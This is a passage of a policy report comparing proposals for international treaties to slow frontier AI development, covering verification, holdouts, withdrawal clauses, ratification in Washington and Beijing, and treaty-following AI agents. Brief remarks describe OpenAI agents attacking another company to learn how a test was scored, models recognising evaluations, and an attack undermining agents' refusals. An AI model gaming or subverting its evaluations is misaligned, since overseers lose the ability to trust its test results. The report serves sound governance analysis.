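The drafters worry most about countries that stay outside the agreement and secret state projects in countries that have joined. A leader who suspected a secret project might decide that abandoning the ban and building superintelligence first was the lesser risk. The draft also lets most existing chips keep running, so a country that openly broke the ban might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but the world would lose the benefits of using AI.

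A sudden scientific advance could also make the limits ineffective. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and counting chips would then achieve little.

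The drafters assumed in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress suggests that this is no longer true. If existing models can do AI research, inspectors would have to check whether anyone was training new models and also what the existing ones were working on, which the drafters call much harder. A version for 2027 would need stricter rules on the use of models, or a much better way to enforce the ban on research.

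### How AI work could move to a holdout

A limit that covers only some countries gives developers a reason to work elsewhere. In a separate essay, MIRI describes several ways this could happen. A member state could secretly move research to an unmonitored country. Companies outside the agreement could avoid the cost of compliance and undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments not to join. Small countries might stay out just to avoid paying for inspections.

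Researchers can also move to a holdout, and a few could make a big difference. According to the draft's commentary, leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, but the head of an Amazon AI laboratory has said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. On that estimate, a holdout that hired 15 of them would have a tenth of the world's most valuable AI talent.

The draft would require each member to stop its citizens and companies from assisting prohibited research anywhere, so a company couldn't evade the rules by hiring an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit, and warning those who go abroad to break the rules that they risk arrest.

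Holdouts would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of the holdouts' AI services. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear powers promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. Members of this agreement would have to go further and assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders.

MIRI is confident that these measures would work for a coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies, but it has no comparable answer if China refuses to join.

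The coalition also needs Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a state, but the drafters point out that Taiwan has solved a similar problem before. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States. It could accept chip inspectors the same way.

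Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that China and all the NATO countries have signed but some weaker states have not. He worries that a non-signatory might obtain enough chips to match the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so he recommends letting a signatory leave on four months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must also give up or disable its large groups of chips. A leader that feared holdouts would much prefer Finke's terms, but its partners would have less time to react if it left for a worse reason.

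### A pact based on warning signs

Some negotiators might prefer an agreement that slows nobody down until warning signs appear. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments choose a set of these signs. If they showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching that ability. Her examples include AI doing much more of its own research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use.

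Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. She doesn't think the United States and China will agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of its own systems. She doesn't expect perfect verification either. She thinks it would be enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each side did better by complying.

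At the start, the United States would have to agree on the warning signs and let someone measure them, which would hardly slow it down. Wagman thinks restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is also constrained, so there would be no pact if China refused.

The leading country will probably see the warning signs first, which makes it hard to agree on who must stop. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its systems cross an agreed threshold in January. If each country stops only when its own systems cross the threshold, American developers stop in January and Chinese developers continue until July, when the American lead is gone. If both countries must stop as soon as either crosses it, China has to pause while six months behind. The United States would want the second rule and China the first. They might compromise by letting China close half the gap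 before it had to stop.

They would also have to choose signs that are both easy to check and closely tied to the danger. Finke finds that these aims usually conflict when negotiators choose conditions for lifting a limit, and the same should apply to conditions for imposing one. A chip count is easy to agree on but may be a poor guide to whether the models running on those chips are safe. A test of deception measures the danger more directly, but models can increasingly recognise tests. A company near the threshold would also be tempted to move the work to a third country where nobody was measuring it, so the pact would have to cover American and Chinese companies wherever they operated.

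Some of the signs on Wagman's list have arguably appeared already. AI does a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company to find out how their test was scored. If the governments set the thresholds below these events, both would have to slow down almost immediately. If they set them well above, the pact would be easier to sign but might take effect too late.

### Preparing an agreement for later

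IFP recommends that the US government prepare now and decide later. Its proposed measures should deal only with serious and irreversible harms and be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They should not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The fourth condition largely rules out making the leader slow down alone. On the first day, the United States would spend money and gather information. For example, IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. If China refused to cooperate, the United States would still have better tests and a better understanding of the danger. Little work would move abroad, because developers wouldn't yet face limits strict enough to justify moving.

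This is probably the easiest proposal for an American president to accept, and it doesn't require anyone to settle how dangerous AI is. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how far AI will advance might still agree on a threshold, since those who think AI will never reach it give up nothing. It also fears that, without preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a general ban on new data centres.

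But the opportunity may not last. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, while the United States and the Soviet Union took about six years to negotiate the INF Treaty. A government that waits for proof that research has become dangerous may have only months to turn its preparations into a treaty. It would do better to negotiate most of the text in advance and leave only the decision to activate the treaty for later.

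MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the governments to do less. They would limit the American-Chinese talks to a modest exchange of good technical practice, with no arms-control-style deal. The talks would cover cyber threats, misuse of AI for weapons and unreliable systems, but not export controls or Chinese access to American models. The United States would give up nothing, but it would have little to offer if it later wanted China to accept a limit, because the talks would exclude the things China most wants.

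### Coalitions of democracies

Under Amodei's three steps, democracies would set limits among themselves before any agreement with China. Members of the coalition he proposed in June would also share advanced chips with each other, according to Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026).

Under this proposal, the leader does restrain itself before its rival, starting with compulsory tests. The coalition can begin without China's consent, which is its big advantage over the MIRI draft. But if China stays out, the coalition can slow down only for as long as it stays ahead.

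Ryan argues that such a group would lack the visibility and legitimacy that any system for managing these risks needs. It couldn't see what was happening in the countries it excluded, which would have no reason to regard its rules as legitimate. A biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments had joined. Unlike this group, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors covered rivals as well as friends. He also thinks democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they exclude the people who must live under those rules.

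Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, with the countries most exposed to cyberattacks and disease helping to set testing standards. A body with broad membership would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This plan is closer to what Beijing says it wants than to American policy. It would also be slow. A decade of negotiations over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the text. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that the leading country might reject the final agreement.

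His objection is strongest against a coalition that never expands. Amodei does plan to approach China, and a small group could test its inspections on itself before offering them to others. The coalition's more immediate problem is that Chinese developers publish models anyone can download. If American companies had to delay their products, customers in Paris or Chicago could switch to a Chinese model the same day. Governments in the coalition could forbid businesses to use untested models, but they would find it much harder to stop individuals from running models they had already downloaded.

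### Starting without either superpower

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no chance of leading in AI, could also act first. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers, and use trade restrictions and other pressure to get the superpowers to join. Finland's September 2026 call for control of frontier models is a much milder version that relies on persuasion.

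The leader would have no duties at first because it wouldn't be a member. The members would also give up little, since few of them have companies that train frontier models. Britain would be an important exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a strict British limit might send its researchers to California.

These countries have power over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory those chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea withheld these goods until China and the United States both accepted limits, neither superpower could object that the other was gaining. But existing chips would keep working for years, and the Netherlands and South Korea depend on trade with both superpowers. South Korea also depends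 on American troops. The threat is believable only if many countries make it together, and even then, withholding the goods would work too slowly to stop a race that might end in a year or two.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal draws partly on aviation and partly on the Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist makes banks wary of dealing with countries that tolerate money laundering.

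If the leader joined before its rival, its companies would have to meet the standard, but they wouldn't face unfair competition in the members' markets because uncertified competitors couldn't sell there. A developer that moved to a lax country would lose its customers, so of the proposals, this one would do the most to keep commercial work from moving. Exporters would also have a reason to lobby for good regulation at home, because one badly run AI company could make the whole country lose its certificate.

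The plan was easier to imagine in 2023, when fewer products depended on AI. Engineers now use AI to design goods and write software of every kind, and an importer can hardly prove that nobody in a car's supply chain used an uncertified model. If members applied the ban strictly to China, it could become nearly a general trade embargo, so they would probably have to limit it to AI services and a few products. The ban also would not deter a government or company that meant to keep its most powerful system for itself, since it would not be exporting that system anyway. The proposal deliberately leaves out military AI.

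### The case against any AI safety treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but refuse any binding limit, mainly because it already leads. They say it could lose that advantage under a limit, and they expect other countries to use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They also argue that authoritarian governments will never be bound by such agreements and that all states tend to cheat when their security is at stake. They add that China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

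This argument is persuasive against a treaty that binds the United States alone. It is less persuasive against MIRI's draft or Wagman's pact, neither of which would limit American developers unless China was bound too. The history is also more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty, which had many. Democracies also decline non-binding texts, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris summit.

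McBride and Thierer also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means, since people within a single country don't. A foreign definition might restrict what AI systems can say and so conflict with the American constitution's free-speech protections. A treaty could avoid much of this by limiting only computing power or a few catastrophic abilities. But MIRI's proposed ban on publishing and teaching some research would raise the free-speech problem again. The United States has restricted nuclear information since 1946, but its courts have never settled whether it may restrict such information when private citizens produce it themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

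Their argument about inspections is the hardest to answer. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, while a given AI model keeps getting cheaper to train. They say inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which no government or company would grant. New verification technology may reduce the access inspectors need, but it doesn't stop training costs from falling, which is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. A treaty that lasts has to become more intrusive or cover less and less of the danger, and someone who dislikes intrusive government could reasonably object to it even if China signed.

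MIRI's drafters reply that the alternative may concentrate power far more, since a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. This depends on how likely superintelligence is, and on this point McBride and Thierer's case has weakened since January 2025, when they wrote that AI was unlikely to create new biological or similar threats. IFP reports that models can now design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. McBride and Thierer's warning about losing the lead still matters, but they weighed it against a danger that looked much smaller than it does now.

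### The proposals compared

For each proposal, the table lists who must join before it binds anyone, what the leader must do first, what brings the main limits into force, and how members would treat holdouts.

| Proposal | Who must join first | Leader's first duty | Trigger for the main limits | Response to holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban | United States and China | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors | Both become parties | No chips, import bans, sanctions, then sabotage or force |
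| Wagman's pact | United States and China | Agree on warning signs and let others check them | A warning sign appears | No pact if China stays out |
| IFP's preparation | Nobody | Pay for testing and verification | Automated research crosses a danger threshold | A longer American lead through export controls |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Nobody | Share good technical practice | None | None |
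| Coalition of democracies | United States and its allies | Test models, then slow down within its lead | Members agree on limits | Export controls |
| Ryan's broad institution | Many states, including rivals | Submit its most dangerous systems for certification | States create the institution | None specified |
| Middle-power coalition | Enough middle powers | None | Members agree on limits | Trade pressure, including on the superpowers |
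| Certification of countries | Enough large markets | Regulate its developers or lose sales | Members close their markets | Import bans and no chips |

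## How could a treaty tie one side's duties to the other's, and who must approve it?

The United States could sign an AI treaty before China does without having to slow down alone. The treaty can make a duty start only when the other side accepts it too, and stop if the other side no longer complies. Drafters have used clauses like these for about a century, with mixed results.

### Waiting for named countries

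A treaty can provide that none of its duties take effect until particular countries have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, lists 44 countries that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. It enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). This means a nuclear-armed country doesn't have to give up testing while a rival continues.

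The same clause has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 179 ratifications in September 2026, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Any one of the nine can block the treaty for everyone, and each can cite another's failure to ratify as its reason for waiting.

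Even so, the treaty has done some good before entering into force. Its monitoring network has 307 certified facilities and already sends data to a centre in Vienna. Only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, and the informal restraint on testing is fragile. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. His energy secretary denied any such plan, and no test had followed by September 2026. The UN's disarmament chief warned that new tests could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

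An AI treaty could require ratification by two named countries instead of the 44 in the nuclear test ban treaty, so only two could block it. The test ban also suggests that inspectors and sensors can start work well before the limits take effect.

### Leaving for "supreme interests"

A government may sign a treaty more readily if it knows it can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country makes that judgement itself, but it must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the partial test ban of 1963, which required notice to the other parties but no explanation.

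North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) showed that the notice period may offer little protection. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served almost all of its notice before suspending an earlier withdrawal, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticized the Security Council for ignoring the exit. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The withdrawal clause still matters, as Iranian legislators were considering the same step in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

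An AI treaty should at least require a new notice period for every withdrawal. The length of that period is harder to settle, because three months' notice would last about as long as the American lead. If both countries kept to a speed limit during the notice period, the leader would lose nothing by waiting. But if the rival was already cheating, the leader would lose some of its lead every week, so the treaty would also need a faster way to suspend the limit.

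### Limits that loosen when outsiders build

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept those caps. Article 21, known as the "escalator clause", let any of the three exceed its caps if it thought that new ships built by France, Italy or another country outside the caps materially affected its security (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It had to tell the other two how many more ships it needed and why, but it did not need their permission or have to leave the treaty. The other two could then add to their own fleets in proportion.

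A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, made one limit depend on whether rivals accepted it. It capped battleship guns at 14 inches, but the cap would rise to 16 inches if any power from the earlier Washington Treaty had not accepted the smaller size by April 1, 1937. Japan refused, so the cap rose, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. The next year Japan wouldn't say how large its new battleships were, so the United States, Britain and France raised the maximum from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

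These clauses worked in that no party had to keep a limit that Japan had rejected. But they did nothing to restrain Japan, and the limits loosened just as war became more likely. An escalator clause would be riskier in AI, because a government that loosened a limit might increase the danger to itself.

### Unequal duties, stages and expiry dates

The 1930 treaty also gave its parties different limits. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve, so Japan's limit was 67% of the American one. But the United States agreed not to complete its sixteenth before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan could therefore have at least 75% as many heavy cruisers as the United States while the treaty lasted, which was more than the 70% it had wanted for its battleships in 1921.

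American officials could tell the Senate they had won eighteen cruisers, and Japanese officials could tell their navy that the Americans wouldn't have all of them for years. An AI treaty might use the same approach. The United States could keep the right to more computing power than China but promise not to use all of it until a later date. This would be easier for China to accept than a permanent ratio based on the present gap of seven to one.

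The treaty also spread the disposal of nine old battleships and battlecruisers over as much as 30 months, so each navy could see whether the others were disposing of their ships before it gave up its last ones. Expiry dates similarly reassure countries, because one that dislikes its share knows it will get another chance to bargain. But they let every country prepare for the treaty's end. Under the 1930 treaty, the ratio was due to turn against Japan soon after the expiry date, which gave Japan a reason not to renew on the same terms.

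### A conditional clause for AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to three duties, each with its own starting point. The periods in the table are invented.

| Duty | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | When both countries sign | When either country leaves the treaty |
| Test new models before internal use | 30 days after both countries admit evaluators to all their frontier developers | When either country expels its evaluators |
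| Wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor | When a joint inspection body first certifies that both countries comply | 45 days after either country misses a monthly certificate |

The speed limit lasts only while both countries are regularly certified as complying, so a country that blocked its own certificate would end the limit for both. That makes the limit easy to escape, but a country would have to do so openly. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, an accused power could block a finding against itself while the other remained obliged to hold back.

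#### A rival that delays

If China signed and then kept postponing the evaluators' visas, the United States would have to report incidents, but it would owe no tests and no waiting period. It would give up some secrecy and lose almost no time. But China would lose nothing by stalling either, and the race would continue. The test ban has been held up in a similar way by nine countries that haven't ratified it. Negotiators could set a deadline like the one in the 1936 gun limit. For example, an American offer to rent computing power to Chinese companies could expire if the evaluators hadn't arrived within a year.

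Delay would do more harm once the speed limit was in effect. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait cut a developer's speed to 60%, so a rival that ignored the wait would gain 0.4 months on the leader every month. If China stopped cooperating the day after receiving a certificate, the next certificate would be due a month later, and the limit would lapse 45 days after that. By then, the United States would have lost about one month of its lead.

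China could then cooperate just long enough to get a new certificate and stop again. Three such rounds would erase a three-month lead. The treaty would therefore need to cap the total uncertified days in a year, and inspectors should refuse a new certificate until they have seen the records for the uncertified period. These rules would not help against a secret project that inspectors never found, because they would keep issuing certificates.

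#### A false alarm

If the three monitoring channels raise false alarms at the rate assumed earlier, there is a 38% chance that at least one of two fully compliant countries will be wrongly flagged within a year. If every alarm ended the speed limit immediately, there would be the same chance of the limit ending by mistake within that year.

The 45-day grace period gives inspectors time to investigate. If they can clear nine out of ten false alarms in that time, the chance that the treaty collapses over a false alarm falls to about 5% a year. A side that was really cheating would also get the 45 days, during which the leader would lose about 0.6 months of its lead. That seems a reasonable loss if the lead is six months. If the lead is only 52 days, the shortest of the earlier estimates, the leader would lose about a third of it during one investigation.

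#### A sudden breakthrough

An escalator clause is best suited to a breakthrough in a third country. If a developer there came close to the American frontier, the United States could cut its waiting period from 60 days to 30, and China could do the same. Neither would have to leave the treaty, and both would go on testing models and reporting incidents. But they would be speeding up when AI was already advancing unexpectedly fast, so they might reasonably agree to try trade pressure on the third country first and shorten the waiting period only if that failed.

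An escalator wouldn't apply if the breakthrough happened in China, since China would be a party. The waiting period would then protect China's lead, and the United States would probably invoke its supreme interests and withdraw. If American developers made the breakthrough, Washington might withdraw because it expected to win. A long notice period protects whichever country falls behind, so negotiators should find it easier to agree on one before anybody knows which country that will be. But the United States has far more computing power, so it may expect to make the discoveries itself and prefer a short notice period.

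### Getting a treaty through Washington

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before a president can ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can defeat one. The nuclear test ban treaty got only 48 votes in 1999. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). Before Finland and Sweden joined NATO, the Senate required the president to certify certain facts. For an AI treaty, it could similarly require proof that China had admitted evaluators. If the Senate changed the treaty's text, China would have to agree.

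Most American agreements avoid this procedure. By one estimate that Mulligan cites, more than 90% are executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote. Congress can approve one by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. This takes a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to get 60 votes there. The president can also make some agreements alone, such as the 1973 agreement that ended the American role in the Vietnam War.

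Courts have never settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. John Yoo, whom Mulligan cites, has argued that an ordinary law is enough for agreements on international commerce but not for arms control. An AI agreement would limit a commercial product, but its supporters often compare it to arms control, so opponents could challenge either description. Precedent favours some flexibility, since in 1972 Congress used ordinary majorities to approve the first SALT agreement, which limited nuclear missiles. But a 1961 law bars presidents from limiting American armaments on their own authority, and it is unclear whether an AI model could count as an armament.

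A president could probably agree alone to share what the government already knows about incidents, but requiring companies to do anything new would be harder. American courts can't enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and lower courts have indicated that a treaty can't by itself create crimes or spend public money. A speed limit would achieve little without penalties or paid inspectors. So even after 67 senators had consented to a treaty, supporters would probably still need a majority in the House of Representatives and another vote in the Senate.

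If Congress failed to pass the law, the United States would still owe the duty to China and would be in default. Drafters can avoid this by adding another condition that testing and waiting periods begin only after both countries have the necessary laws in force. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for example, might supply part of the American law on testing. Lawsuits would remain a risk, because a judge could suspend the law while a company challenged it. Chinese officials would then see an American developer moving ahead with a court's permission.

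### Leaving is easier than joining

A Senate vote makes an American promise hard to give but doesn't make it hard to withdraw. The Constitution doesn't mention leaving treaties, and presidents have done so without asking the Senate. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave more than 60 international agreements and organisations. One was the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved unanimously. No other country has ever left it, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

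Courts have repeatedly declined to intervene when presidents withdraw from treaties. Senator Barry Goldwater sued after President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power to end it. A district court also refused to rule when members of Congress challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Just Security, the mainstream legal view is that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it. Most lawyers who hold this view would make an exception where Congress has already limited withdrawal.

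Congress has tried to limit the president's power to leave treaties. In 2019 it required four months' warning before the United States could begin to leave Open Skies, a treaty that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other. The Justice Department said the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive authority. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, thinks presidents have no general power to withdraw alone. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would require the same kind of approval as joining it, but no court has adopted it.

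A later president could also rejoin. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 vote would still authorise a return to the climate convention, which would take effect after 90 days. That would help supporters of a treaty, but a Chinese negotiator might conclude that American duties could end and resume with each election.

The law that carried out an AI treaty would be more durable than the treaty, because leaving the treaty would not repeal an act of Congress. American companies would still have to test their models until Congress changed the law or it lapsed under its own terms. China should therefore care at least as much about the American law as about the Senate's vote. But Congress would probably want the law to lapse if China stopped complying. If the president alone decided when that had happened, a president who wanted to escape the law could simply declare that China was cheating.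 That would be harder if the law required a certificate from the joint inspection body.

### Approval and enforcement in China

Formal approval should be much easier in Beijing. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that usually meets every two months, decides whether to ratify important treaties. The Communist Party controls the committee, so Xi Jinping and other Party leaders make the real decision. But they can leave a signed treaty unratified for decades, as they have with the nuclear test ban, signed in 1996, and the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, signed in 1998.

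China would also need new domestic rules, because its current measures on generative AI exempt research and internal use. The government can write rules quickly, but it is less certain that officials throughout the country would apply them. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed their behaviour only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Chinese regulators have also tended to enforce AI rules selectively and in short campaigns.

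Local officials might protect an AI company for similar reasons. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, and some poorer regions have made AI a source of both. Anhui province champions the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou province has attracted large data centres. To shield such a company, an official could warn it before an inspection or edit its safety reports. National regulators, who answer to the same Party as the officials, might be unable or unwilling to object.

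The comparison with factories is limited because China has thousands of polluting plants but only a few frontier developers, and its leaders can act quickly against a company that worries them. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. This suggests that Beijing could enforce a speed limit on AI development if its leaders wanted one. It gives less reason to expect that independent regulators would keep enforcing the limit after the leaders lost interest.

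A treaty could deal with this by checking developers directly instead of relying on the Chinese government's assurances. International inspectors already visit some Chinese civilian nuclear sites and work with Chinese regulators who are not independent of the Party. Evaluators inside AI companies could do the same. If they found that a local official had helped a company cheat, the 45-day grace period would give Beijing time to punish both before the speed limit lapsed.

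### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

Governments might eventually build some of their promises into AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that obey their users unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a treaty imposed a 60-day waiting period, for example, an agent at a government laboratory would refuse an order to start designing a successor on the twentieth day. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war.

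AI agents that refuse forbidden work could ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. If a state could prove that all its agents would refuse such work, its rival would need to see less of what they were doing. These agents could also make a secret project harder to automate, so that it again needed hundreds of people who might reveal it.

Proving this would be difficult, however. A rival would have to know that the treaty-following version was the one running, which is one of the hardest things for inspectors to check. The state could also keep another model without the restriction. Because an agent might misread the treaty, the paper suggests that agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or that states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. It also argues that an agent's actions should legally count as those of the state that deployed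 it, so that a government couldn't blame its software for a violation.

The paper deliberately leaves out agents that private companies deploy, although companies do most frontier AI research. The idea also assumes that developers can make agents reliably refuse, which the attack on Hugging Face gives good reason to doubt. If developers do learn to control their agents, the technique will work best for models that stay on monitored computers, because anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to ignore the treaty.
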